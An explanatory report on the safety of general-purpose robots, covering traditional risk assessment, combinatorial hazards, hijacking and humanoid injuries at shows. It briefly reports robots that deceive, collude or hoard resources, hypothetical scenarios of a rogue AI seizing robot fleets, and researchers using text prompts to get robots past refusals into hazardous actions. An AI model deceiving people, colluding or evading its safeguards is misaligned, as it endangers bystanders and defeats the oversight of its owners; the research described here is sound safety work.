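# General-purpose robots: why a wide range of tasks makes testing and human oversight harder

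## What is a general-purpose robot, and how were single-task robots made safe?

A general-purpose robot is meant to carry out many different tasks on instruction, including tasks its makers did not specify when they designed it. Research papers often call it a "generalist robot". A single-task robot does one job or a short, fixed list of jobs, and engineers design, install and assess it for that work. China has more industrial robots than any other country, and most of them are fixed, single-purpose machines, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. Robot safety practice developed around machines of this kind.

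A welding arm in a car plant, for example, is bolted to the floor inside a fence. Car bodies arrive in the same position every time, and the arm follows the same path along each one. Anyone judging its safety can find out what it will weld, which torch it will use, and who has a reason to open the gate.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a household robot told to "clean the kitchen" to show what an instruction can leave out. The owner also expects the robot not to mix bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas, but would hardly think to say so. The robot could move slowly, touch nobody and still poison the household. This is a contextual hazard, meaning a danger that depends on what objects are, who is present or what happened earlier, and not only on positions, speeds and forces.

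### The traditional method, step by step

Engineers made the welding arm safe through a risk assessment. They listed the machine's hazards in its intended and foreseeable use, and estimated how likely and severe each harm was. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, describes a seven-step version in its technical manual for inspectors.

The manual's glossary defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable, multifunctional manipulator", so the same bare arm could weld, paint or stack boxes. It becomes a single-task machine when an integrator, the company that builds it into a production line, gives it a tool, a program and a location. OSHA calls the result a robot application, and the assessment covers the application rather than the arm alone. Two identical arms in one plant need separate assessments because they may handle different parts, or one may be against a wall and the other next to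 a walkway.

The assessment team begins with the intended use. It writes down the normal and unusual sequences of operation, the contact with workers that the job requires, the repairs, cleaning and misuse it can reasonably expect, and the space in which the arm may move. Annex I of the EU's Machinery Directive, *Essential health and safety requirements*, likewise requires a manufacturer to start by determining the machine's limits, including its intended use and "any reasonably foreseeable misuse", and identifying the hazards. The European Commission's later proposal for a new machinery law, in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), defines intended use as use that follows the instructions, and foreseeable misuse as use that departs from them in a way that people predictably will.

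Next the team lists every task that each person near the machine will perform, down to changing a lamp above the cell. Beside each task it writes the hazards: crushing between arm and fixture, burns, electric shock, welding fumes. For every pair of task and hazard it then makes three estimates:

- how bad the injury could be
- how often, and for how long, someone is exposed
- whether that person could notice the danger and get out of the way

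Together these give a risk level, which determines how reliable each safety function has to be. A safety function is a part of the control system that, for example, stops the arm when a gate opens.

The preferred way to protect workers is to design the hazard out. If that fails, the next choice is to install fences, interlocked gates, light curtains or floor scanners. Warnings, training and protective clothing come last. For any risk rated medium or higher before protective measures are added, OSHA calls for safe design or safeguarding as the main protection. When a worker enters the fenced space, the arm normally goes into a safe state, in which it can't harm anyone, such as standing still. Sometimes a programmer has to be inside with the power on to teach the arm its path. The arm then moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the programmer holds a spring-loaded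 switch in its middle position. The arm stops if the programmer lets go of the switch or clenches it in a panic.

Some robots share their space with workers and have no fence. A scanner may slow the arm as a person approaches and stop it before contact. A worker may guide the arm by hand. The controller may also limit force and power so that a bump doesn't injure anyone. This requires a team to work out which parts of the body the robot could strike, and whether the person could recoil or would be pinned against something. The team then measures the force and pressure in each case and compares them with published limits for that part of the body.

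The last step is validation. The team reviews its own estimates and signs the assessment, and the integrator tests the finished installation on site, with its actual power supply, neighbouring machines and surroundings. Nobody should do hazardous work there until validation is complete. The employer then checks periodically that the conditions of use have not changed and that the stopping performance and safety settings are still correct. If someone alters the application, the team reviews the assessment.

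The method has never prevented every accident. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies which found that many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during installation, programming or maintenance. In one case, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the cell was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent its signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker. The cell had followed its program, but nobody had safeguarded the task of wiping the reflector. Even for a robot fixed in place, safeguarding tends to fail on tasks that are missing from the list.

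### Which steps need a known task

Nearly all of them do, though not to the same degree.

| Step | What the welding team can write down | What is missing for "clean the kitchen" |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | One operation, its sequences and its space | A boundary: cleaning may involve knives, a hot stove, chemicals or a pet's bowl |
| Hazard list | The hazards of one torch and one kind of workpiece | The objects, which differ between homes and from day to day |
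| Risk estimate | Who is exposed, how often and for how long | Any stable figure for exposure, or for a child's ability to get away |
| Fence | A line that workers stay behind | People who can stay behind it |
| Force limits | Measured contacts with a known tool | The tool, which changes with the task |
| Validation | A test of the finished installation | A finished installation |

A fence depends less on knowledge of the task than other safeguards do. It protects people from any movement that stays inside it, planned or not, but in a home people share the robot's space. Force limits also carry over in part, since a human hand tolerates the same pressure in a kitchen as in a factory, but they don't account for the object in the gripper. OSHA warns that even robots that lift no more than 3 kilograms, and look harmless, can end up in very dangerous applications. A force that is harmless when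 applied by a rubber fingertip can injure someone when the robot is holding a paring knife, and force limits don't protect people from chemicals such as bleach.

### Breadth, body and learned control

People who discuss general-purpose robots usually picture a humanoid that is run by a large learned model and does whatever people ask. A robot can have some of these three properties without the others.

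A robot doesn't need a human shape or machine learning to do a wide range of tasks. A bomb-disposal vehicle with tracks and an arm can open a door, cut a wire or carry off a bag because a person controls it directly from a distance. This is called teleoperation, and the vehicle's generality comes entirely from its operator.

A humanoid robot is one with a roughly human body plan, and the word describes nothing else. Many of the humanoids that dance and kickbox in company videos have the body without the breadth. MERICS reports that they seldom act autonomously in real time, and that their makers have either programmed the performance in advance or have someone teleoperating the machine. (The movements themselves may still be learned. Unitree, a large Chinese maker, trains its robots in simulation.)

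Learned control can be just as narrow. The Chinese company Galbot has built three learned models for its G1 robot, one for grasping, one for navigation and one for work in shops. MERICS cites the models' narrow scope as a sign of how hard full autonomy is. An arm bolted to a table and controlled by a grasping model like Galbot's would have learned control but neither of the other two properties.

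Definitions of "humanoid" vary, which affects how many are counted. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) defines a humanoid as having a torso, sensors in a head, two arms, two legs and dexterous hands, and gives separate labels to versions that stand still, roll on wheels or lack such hands. According to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's statistics body, requires a human-like appearance and autonomous operation in places designed for people, but not legs. Neither definition sets a minimum number of tasks.

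The three properties often occur together for good reasons. Liu and colleagues point out that a robot of human size can use existing doors, stairs and tools, so a building needs little conversion, and that developers can train it on plentiful recordings of people at work. A large learned model then gives the robot one set of software for many jobs. But the human shape is a design choice, and it has drawbacks. A robot with two rigid legs can need very complex software to cope with every change of ground. Researchers have built an experimental robot called GOAT that changes shape instead, rolling downhill as a ball and driving on flat ground.

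Each property also needs its own remedy. A two-legged robot that carries the same crate all day can still fall on somebody. Wheels would largely prevent such falls but would do nothing about the bleach. A learned grasping model may fail on an object unlike any in its training data, even if grasping is its only job, and the remedy is better data and testing. The problem comes from breadth only in a third case, where an operator uses a teleoperated arm with no learned parts for a task that nobody has assessed.

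### How a robot takes an instruction that nobody listed

Older robot software consists of separate modules for perceiving, planning and moving, each written for particular tasks. Large AI models have changed this in two ways. *On the Horizon* (2026), a technology survey from the US Government Accountability Office, explains both with the command "bring me the coffee from the table".

In the more modular design, developers connect existing models. A vision-language model, which relates images to words, identifies a glass of soda and a cup of coffee on the table. A language model breaks the command into steps: pick up the cup, avoid the glass, carry the coffee to the user, and put it down within reach. A third module turns each step into motion. Connecting the models causes problems. The language model wasn't built for robots, so its plan may include picking up the cup without accounting for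 whether the arm can reach it or the grip is slipping. Passing information between models also takes time, and someone may have moved the cup before the plan is ready.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) merges these parts into a single network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into movements. If someone moves the cup, the next images show its new position and the arm changes path. A VLA is one kind of robot foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and use to control robots across many tasks. Developers usually train the model first on a large and varied collection of data from different robots, both mobile and stationary. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a modest amount of data for a particular job, such as cooking certain dishes. GAO reports that robots using recent models of this kind have cleaned kitchens and bedrooms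 whose layouts were new to them.

Both designs accept instructions that nobody listed in advance, because the model has learned from broad data how words relate to objects and actions. Giving the welding arm a new task means writing a new program, whereas these robots can be given one in a sentence. Unless somebody adds a list of permitted tasks, the model will produce some plan or movement for "wipe the stove" or "warm the baby's bottle" whether or not a developer ever considered the request.

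A general-purpose robot may accept an instruction but carry it out poorly. GAO warns that such robots may do worse in situations their training data did not cover, and may misperceive a scene or base a plan on something that is not there. Sinha and colleagues use a definition of a generalist robot based on its inputs, which are a task instruction and sensor observations. A robot with only three reliable skills could meet that definition, so breadth is better treated as a matter of degree.

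The planner lists its steps in words, so a person or a program could check them before the arm moves. But a VLA in its plain form goes from image to motion without producing such a list.

### How many there are, and what they do now

China produced more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, Global Times reported from an industry ministry briefing. That is more than three times the 12,800 it made in all of 2025, which MERICS puts at about 90 percent of the world total. The ministry expects more than 100,000 for the full year and counts over 400 models, according to Zhang Jiaqi (2026), in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*.

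IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* gives a much smaller sales figure, about 7,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. That count covers only full-size machines, taller than 140 centimetres, and Reuters notes that it leaves out consumer and military models. These exclusions probably explain much of the gap. Many of those 7,000 robots did no productive work. Research institutions bought them, or companies used them to generate training data for AI models.

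Conventional robots still far outnumber general-purpose ones. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and now have 5 million in operation, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

Most robots sold as general-purpose do only a few tasks today. IFR describes most current uses of humanoids as specialized and often dependent on teleoperation. Humanoids made by UBTech, for example, are being tested in Chinese electric-car plants for quality inspection, simple assembly and sorting. A humanoid that sorts parts at one station is, for now, a single-task robot, and the traditional method still works for it. A team can list its tasks, measure its forces and validate the station. Problems arise when the owner gives the same robot another job, perhaps just by telling it to do so, and nobody repeats the assessment.

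## How does the risk change when one machine can do many tasks?

Suppose the owner of a parts-sorting humanoid sends it to mop the canteen. Its motors and software stay the same, but now the floor is wet, people are eating nearby and the cleaning cupboard is full of chemicals. Sinha and colleagues group the dangers of such a machine into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors.

Contextual hazards here include ordinary physical dangers, because there is no sharp line between these and dangers that depend on meaning. For physical dangers, engineers can write down the states to avoid, such as a collision, a fall or excessive force, and control theory offers strong assurances that a robot will stay out of them. Sinha and colleagues call the other end of the range semantic safety, where the danger depends on what things are and what people will do with them. A robot shouldn't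 hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, though the same movement is fine if an adult is holding out a hand. Semantic hazards also tend to take longer to cause harm. A collision hurts at once, but a blanket left on a space heater may catch fire after the robot has gone to another room.

Misalignment means that the robot acts against the values of the people affected, or of society, even though its user meant no harm. The plan may be at fault, as when a robot plans to turn off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. The movement may also be at fault, as when a robot has a sensible plan to pick up a bag of chips but crushes them. Or the plan and the movement may not match, so that someone who reads the plan learns little about what the arm will do. Sinha and colleagues also list robots that hoard resources, deceive people or collude with each other, but the work they cite for these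 behaviors is about AI in general or language models, not observed robots.

Adversarial actors are people who misuse a robot they control or break into one they don't.

The headings overlap. Sinha and colleagues use the power cut to illustrate both context and misalignment, and the bleach and ammonia in the kitchen could go under either. The remedy depends on what went wrong inside the robot. Teaching it that the two chemicals react would help if it didn't know, but not if it knew and mixed them anyway because the floor comes out cleaner.

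*Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by the kind of harm (physical, informational, economic or social) rather than by cause. It includes job losses and unclear liability, which Sinha and colleagues' list leaves out. But sorting by cause is more useful for understanding what a wider range of tasks changes. All three causes that Sinha and colleagues name can also be present in single-task robots. A wider range of tasks mainly affects how many different hazards there are and how much an attacker could do.

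### Why hazards outgrow the task list

A household robot might have 20 skills, such as pouring, wiping and handing things over, and work in a home with 50 kinds of object and 10 kinds of bystander, from a crawling baby to a visiting plumber. That makes 20 × 50 × 10 = 10,000 combinations of skill, object and bystander. A welding arm with one skill, five kinds of part and three kinds of worker nearby has 15.

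Adding a twenty-first skill creates 500 more combinations, an increase of 5 percent. But new jobs also bring new objects and new people, which makes the total grow much faster. If skills, objects and people all double in number, the combinations rise eightfold, from 10,000 to 80,000. GAO expects general-purpose robots to interact with people more, and in more ways, than task-oriented robots do now.

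The figure of 10,000 also leaves out how objects are arranged, though many hazards involve two objects in a particular arrangement. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) represents a hazard as a pair of objects plus a spatial relation to avoid, such as a container of liquid above an electronic device. The order within the pair matters because a laptop above a glass of water is a different situation from a glass of water above a laptop. Fifty kinds of object form 2,450 ordered pairs.

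Whether an action is safe can also depend on what the robot did earlier. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a robot that has loosened a container's lid must remember this later, because some ways of gripping the container are no longer safe. *LEASH* (2026) introduces a set of safety tests for robots, including a category of tasks in which forgetting earlier information can lead to harm. With 20 skills and 50 objects, a robot has 1,000 possible actions and therefore 1,000ⁿ possible sequences of *n* actions, multiplied by 10 to account for the bystanders.

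| What a reviewer counts | Combinations | Working time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| One skill, one object, one bystander | 10,000 | 4 weeks |
| The same with two different objects, in order | 490,000 | 4 years |
| Two actions in a row | 10 million | 83 years |
| Three actions in a row | 10 billion | 83,000 years |

Many of these sequences make no sense, and a reviewer could quickly rule out whole blocks of them. But the table also assumes that every object is always in the same condition. In *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a set of household safety tests, wiping a stove burner is safe when the burner is cold but dangerous when it is hot. *CAPSafe* applies 41 hazard causes of this kind to 181 simulated household scenes, which produces 732,370 pairs of an action and a scene, some safe and some not.

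Hazards can also interact, so that a safeguard against one causes another. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that delivers hot soup while a child is playing. A team that assessed each hazard separately would list "spill" and "collision", and would probably add an emergency stop to prevent the collision. But when the child runs in front of the robot, the emergency stop makes the soup spill and scald the child.

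Chen and colleagues propose a way to find such hazards without a fixed task list. Their method breaks an instruction into risk factors, looks up the physical properties of each, and has a language model work out how up to three factors might interact. It produced 365 hazards from 48 starting scenarios. Because a language model wrote the hazards, the total shows how quickly combining factors lengthens the list, but it doesn't estimate how many accidents would happen.

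A robot's sensors also limit it. Engineers can choose a single-task robot's sensors to suit its task, but a general-purpose robot has to manage each new task with the sensors it already has. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot with no sense of smell can't detect spoiled milk before serving it. A missing sensor like this does no harm until someone gives the robot a task that requires it.

Self-driving cars also work in public among strangers, but Alt and colleagues note that safety for cars centres on avoiding collisions, while most physical tasks require contact. A kitchen robot has to touch food, knives, hot pans and sometimes people, and no single rule separates good contact from bad. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, adds that streets have traffic laws and predictable geometry, which kitchens and hospital rooms lack.

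### Why it doesn't help that most combinations are harmless

Nearly all of the 10,000 combinations are ordinary, such as wiping a table while a plumber is there or handing a spoon to a grandmother. Suppose only ten could seriously hurt somebody. A tester who picked 100 combinations at random would miss all ten about 90 percent of the time.

Dangerous combinations often have parts that look safe. Cleaning products that are safe enough alone may be dangerous when mixed. Barez describes a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A reviewer therefore can't establish that a task is safe by checking "pouring", "kettle" and "child" separately.

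The count overstates the difficulty in one respect. Farag and colleagues got their 732,370 cases from only 41 causes, and a robot that understood the causes wouldn't need the list of cases. Some of the analysis also carries over from one home to the next. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) proposes a check that starts with the hazards inherent in an action and a type of object, then adds those specific to the room and the people in it. An engineer could identify the inherent hazards of pouring boiling water and reuse that analysis everywhere.

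This works only if the list of causes is close to complete. Farag and colleagues listed 41 causes for their tests, but there could easily be another in a real household. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes common-sense safety constraints as "hard to exhaustively enumerate".

The best reply to the combinatorial argument comes from software testing. NIST, the US standards agency, finds that most software failures result from one or two factors, progressively fewer from three or more, and none it has seen from more than six. Testers can therefore skip most full combinations, as long as every combination of a few factors appears in at least one test. For the household robot, 1,000 well-chosen tests, a tenth of the full number, would cover every pairing of skill with object, skill with bystander, and object with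 bystander.

The tests would probably still miss the blueberry hazard, which depends on three factors at once (handing over, a blueberry and a one-year-old). A set of 1,000 tests would have only a one-in-ten chance of including that combination. NIST recommends covering groups of four to six factors where the stakes are high, but it also advises testers to keep each factor to fewer than about ten values. Covering every group of four takes at least 10,000 tests with ten values per factor, and at least 6.25 million with 50. Someone also has to name the factors beforehand, and a tester who never thinks of loosened lids won't include them.

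NIST's finding is about software and may not hold for robots run by learned models. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing such models, treats it as an assumption that most failures need only a few factors. Investigators could check this by counting how many conditions had to be true at the same time in each robot accident or near miss. If two or three are nearly always enough, the ten billion in the table hardly matters, and a moderate test set would catch a large share of failures. But if failures often need five or six, tests that cover only small groups of factors would make robots look safer than they are.

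### What a hijacker or a careless owner could do

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. DJI's servers mistakenly gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, 2026). He could watch live video from strangers' homes, turn on the microphones and put together floor plans. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, and DJI issued a fix (OECD, *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach*, 2026).

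An intruder who takes control of a robot vacuum can spy, and could perhaps trip somebody with it. A humanoid with working hands also has cameras and microphones, and might be able to unlock the front door, turn on the gas or pick up a knife. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, concludes that general-purpose robots present greater risks than specialised ones. It calls robotic capabilities "impact multipliers" because the abilities that make a robot useful to its owner are equally useful to an attacker.

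People can misuse a robot without hacking into it. Sinha and colleagues describe a range of intent, from an owner curious whether the robot will obey a slightly unsafe request to someone who wants to injure a particular person. Ordinary users fall in between when they accidentally trigger unsafe behaviour with a request that the designers never anticipated. The more skills the robot has, the more such requests there are. Barez reports that he and colleagues used text alone to get a range of AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things, although the same systems had refused openly malicious commands.

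This argument concerns how much harm a hijacked robot could do. The likelihood of a hijacking depends more on the quality of the security, how the robot connects to other devices and how many units share the same flaw. Intruders can reach humanoids as well as vacuums. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a security researcher took full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid from nearby without a password. The same article describes the practical risk to most British households as small at present.

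A robot with more skills doesn't always cause more severe harm either. The privacy breach in the vacuum case came from cameras, microphones and a network connection, and a humanoid with the same sensors would have exposed much the same rooms. A self-driving car does only one job, but its weight and speed make it deadlier under an attacker's control than a slow household robot that can do fifty. Vermeer and colleagues include hijacked cars and drones in their scenarios. A wide range of skills gives an attacker more kinds of harm to choose from, but the severity of the worst single harm may depend more on the machine's mass, speed and strength.

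In their most extreme scenarios, which are hypothetical, a hostile state or a rogue AI takes over large numbers of robots and attacks ports and fuel depots. These scenarios assume that many capable robots share a weakness. Security teams could check smaller claims more easily by staging takeovers of robots with similar size, sensors and connections but different ranges of skill, then comparing what they manage to do with each before someone intervenes.

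### Potential tasks and permitted tasks

A robot's potential tasks are everything its body and software can do. Its permitted tasks are the ones that the maker, the owner and the software allow in a particular place. Accidents come from permitted tasks as long as those limits hold, but a hijacker ignores the limits, so the harm from a hijacking depends on the robot's potential tasks.

This weakens the claim that general-purpose robots are riskier. If the sorting humanoid never leaves its station, it may use one skill on five kinds of part near two kinds of worker, which makes ten combinations. Its unused ability to mop floors adds almost nothing to the risk of an accident. Vermeer and colleagues likewise judge risk by capability and setting together. They would usually allow a robot vacuum in a home or an office but would ban it from the Oval Office, where even a machine this limited could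 be used for espionage or sabotage.

Limits on a robot's tasks differ in strength. If only the manual restricts the robot to sorting, anyone who can talk to it can still give it another job. Software that refuses other jobs is a stronger limit, though an intruder with full control might remove it. Leaving out hardware is the strongest, since a robot without hands can't pick up a knife no matter who controls it. For this reason, one of RAND's proposals is to omit any hardware a job doesn't need.

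Operators could check how well these limits work in practice by logging how often a robot meant for one task is given another, and whether anyone repeats the risk assessment when that happens. Researchers could then compare injuries per hour of use between robots of the same model that are kept to one task and those in open-ended use. If the robots kept to one task hurt people no more often than ordinary single-task machines do, their unused abilities add little to accidents, and the remaining concern about them is security.

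### Could a wide range of tasks make robots safer?

Being able to do many tasks might make a robot safer if the training that makes it versatile also teaches it caution. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of an instruction to grasp a chainsaw and cut the leg off a table. This is reasonable for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. A model trained only to grasp things cannot tell the two situations apart, while one trained on a broad range of text and images has at least some chance of doing so.

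Sermanet and colleagues tested broadly trained models on questions based partly on altered pictures of homes and offices and partly on hospital injury reports. When they added written safety rules, the best agreement with human judgements was 84.3 percent. Newer models may well do better, but answering questions about safety is easier than acting safely. Alt and colleagues point to models that identified a risk in the abstract but then failed to act safely in a concrete situation. Farag and colleagues found models better at recognising hazards than at planning around them.

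To test this directly, researchers could put a broadly trained model and a narrowly trained one on the same robot, give both the same job, and plant hazards that neither developer had seen. They should count dangerous actions, not wrong answers. If the broadly trained model did better, that would be a reason to use broad training, but not necessarily to let the robot do every task. An owner could restrict the robot to one task and still benefit from the model's caution without the 10,000 combinations, though a hijacker could still use its other abilities.

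Robots may also reduce harm by doing dangerous work in place of people. GAO suggests they could rescue people from areas that humans can't enter after a hazardous waste spill, and inspect or repair electrical grids and underground pipes. Vermeer and colleagues worry about hijacking but think the benefits of robotic capabilities probably outweigh the risks in most settings.

Some evidence points the other way. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of more industrial injuries after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. The timing doesn't prove that the robots caused the increase, and a robot with AI control may still have only one task. But the reports are a reason not to assume that a workplace becomes safer as soon as a machine takes over the hard part of the job.

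Specialised machines could provide some of the same benefit. A crawler can inspect a pipe, and bomb-disposal teams have long used teleoperated vehicles. A general-purpose robot has the clearest advantage where the work changes from hour to hour, as at a collapsed building. To find out whether it prevents injuries, researchers would need to count injuries per completed job, including those to bystanders and maintenance workers, and compare that rate with the rates for human crews and the best specialised machine.

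## What have deployments and accidents shown so far?

Humanoids in factories mostly work where nobody can touch them. The worst known injuries have happened at shows, where children often stand within reach of the robots' feet.

### Digit behind plexiglass

Digit, a two-legged robot from the Oregon company Agility Robotics, has the best-documented factory job. It works in Cheraw, South Carolina, at a plant owned by the German car-parts maker Schaeffler. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it carrying 25-pound baskets of parts from a stamping press to a conveyor belt, a trip of about a minute. It works two four-hour shifts and recharges in between. In *Welcome aboard Robo*, an article on Schaeffler's site, Carstens describes a slightly different job, loading and unloading a washing machine, which Digit has done since the beginning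 of 2025.

Both jobs are fixed. Agility's engineers map the site beforehand and configure each task there by entering the pickup point, the drop-off point and the type of object. Digit has a humanoid body, but it does only one task at Cheraw.

Digit is 1.75 metres tall, weighs just under 65 kilograms and can't yet detect people, so it works inside a plexiglass enclosure. Futurism's *Call The Sitter*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that an Agility contractor watches the robot during its eight hours of work. The job therefore still occupies one person, as it did before the robot took over from a worker who is now a supervisor. Agility says a Digit costs $10 to $25 an hour, compared with $20 for an entry-level worker at the plant, but it's unclear whether Agility's figure includes the contractor.

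Other sites have barriers too. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* states that every humanoid the company has deployed works behind them when its movement or balance could endanger employees. The chip company NVIDIA, a supplier to Agility, describes Agility's Digit robots in a Georgia warehouse as working "alongside human crews". Both accounts could be true if the crews are on the other side of a barrier. Agility wants its next model to share a space with people, at a safe distance and without barriers. Until it does, an accident-free record for Digit is as much evidence of the barriers' effectiveness as of the robot's own safety.

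Other factory humanoids also do narrow jobs. Kepler Robotics, a Chinese company, has one that carries loads of up to 30 kilograms, according to MERICS. MERICS also cites UBTech's founder as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* cites a McKinsey consultant's estimate that about 200 humanoids work in factories.

### Injuries at shows

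Entertainment is a much less controlled workplace. China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) cites estimates that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed 10 billion in 2026. An amusement park manager, whom the magazine calls Huang Nan, said that anyone who could afford a robot could enter the business because the remote control takes little skill to use. Huang's park has four trained operators. It assigns an operator and a safety steward to each show, and they move the crowd back before the robot makes any large movement. But the industry has no common standard, and Huang said such precautions depend entirely on the operators' own discipline.

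The worst injury reported so far seems to have happened at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, on November 12, 2025. A robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten class visit. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*. A staff member was operating the robot by remote control. The museum said he misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot incorrectly.

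The girl's mother, who has watched the security video, told Ziniu News in *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) that the robot approached the children, took two more steps and spun with one leg raised while her daughter stood still. The museum describes the event as a rehearsal, not a scheduled show, although the class was standing around the robot. The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's operating log and any investigation report, but had received none of these by late August 2026. Operator error is plausible, but that explanation comes from one of the parties to the dispute, and the log that could confirm it isn't public.

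The company that ran the show settled with the family that month and confirmed that the robot was a Unitree, as Yangcheng Evening News reported in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026). The museum still puts on robot shows, and its staff told reporters that the Unitree now usually dances and makes simple gestures.

On June 1, 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and notes that children stood near it without clear barriers. *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) reports that the boy was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that staff were "slow to react".

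Reports that a person was controlling the robot rest on the account of the boy's parent, who told a Chinese newspaper that the park's manager was operating it (Lin, *新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地*). Even if the parent is right, the manager may have triggered that particular kick or only started a stored routine that included it. A malfunction is also possible, since nobody has established the cause.

China Newsweek describes another case, from a shopping centre in Chengdu in February 2026. A humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator, who was bruised. There was no physical barrier there either. The magazine does not explain why the robot left its path.

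### The engineer in Shaoxing and the customer in Saratov

On September 7, 2026, a humanoid robot in Shaoxing, China, kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand. The engineer dodged another kick, picked up the remote and regained control of the robot. He was unhurt, according to Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*.

The reports differ on the cause. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reports that the developers blamed either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. But according to Khaama Press, neither the developers nor the authorities had announced a cause. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) reports that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed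 the robot to mimic human movements.

adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026) describes the video in more detail. The engineer starts the robot's program, the kick comes a few seconds later, and the sequence ends with what looks like a martial-arts bow. This suggests another possibility, that the robot was running through a stored routine and the engineer was standing in its way. The robot's log would probably settle the matter.

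The engineer was holding the remote within range of the robot's foot, so a single kick left him unable to control it. Staff at a California hot-pot restaurant also had trouble stopping a robot. Zwiezen reported in March 2026 that three employees had to restrain it when it kept dancing.

Less is known about a case in the Russian city of Saratov, where a shop used a humanoid called "Syoma" to attract customers and advise them on electronics. Security video shows a customer pushing the robot, which soon moves towards him and makes several kicking movements before employees step in to stop it. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report, says the movements could have come from the robot's programming, sensors that detected the push or a remote operator. It mentions no injury. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing*,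 an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, refers to the event's "staged nature", but the entry mixes several unrelated stories and is weak evidence.

### What caused the accidents?

A wide range of tasks doesn't appear to have caused any of these accidents. The robots in Xiangyang, Urumqi and Shaoxing were doing martial-arts moves, and the incident with the shop robot in Saratov involved a push, not an unfamiliar request. For each of the other possible causes, it helps to ask whether the accident would still have happened if only that cause had been different. The table includes a December 2025 test in which a Unitree G1 copying human movements kicked an engineer and caused him pain, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025).

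| Incident | Did the humanoid body matter? | Did learned control matter? | Was separation poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang | Yes, it was a kick | No evidence; the museum blames the operator | Yes, no barrier |
| G1 test | Yes, it was a kick | Possibly, in copying the movements | Yes, engineer within reach |
| Chengdu | Probably not; a wheeled robot could also hit someone | Unknown | Yes, no barrier |
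| Urumqi | Yes, it was a kick | Unknown | Yes, no clear barrier |
| Shaoxing | Yes, it was a kick | Unknown | Yes, engineer within reach |
| Saratov | Yes, for the kicking movements | Unknown | Yes, customer could push the robot |

Learned control is the hardest of these to judge because a robot can use it to keep its balance, to select its actions, or both. Given Unitree's training in simulation, a learned program may well have kept the G1 upright as it kicked, but an operator or a fixed script could have triggered the kick and set its timing.

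Every row involves poor separation between people and the robot, which explains why the robot could reach somebody but not why it moved as it did. A fence would have protected the spectators whatever the cause of the movement. The accidents are mostly evidence that people left out an old and effective safeguard, which is a reason to restore it at shows. They are little help in working out how to protect people in a home, where a fence isn't an option.

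The lack of recorded accidents caused by a robot's wide range of tasks isn't very reassuring either. Few robots yet do open-ended work among untrained people, so such accidents have had few chances to happen. They may also be harder to recognize. Video of a robot's kick in front of a crowd spreads, but a fire that started because a robot left a blanket on a heater might be recorded only as a house fire.

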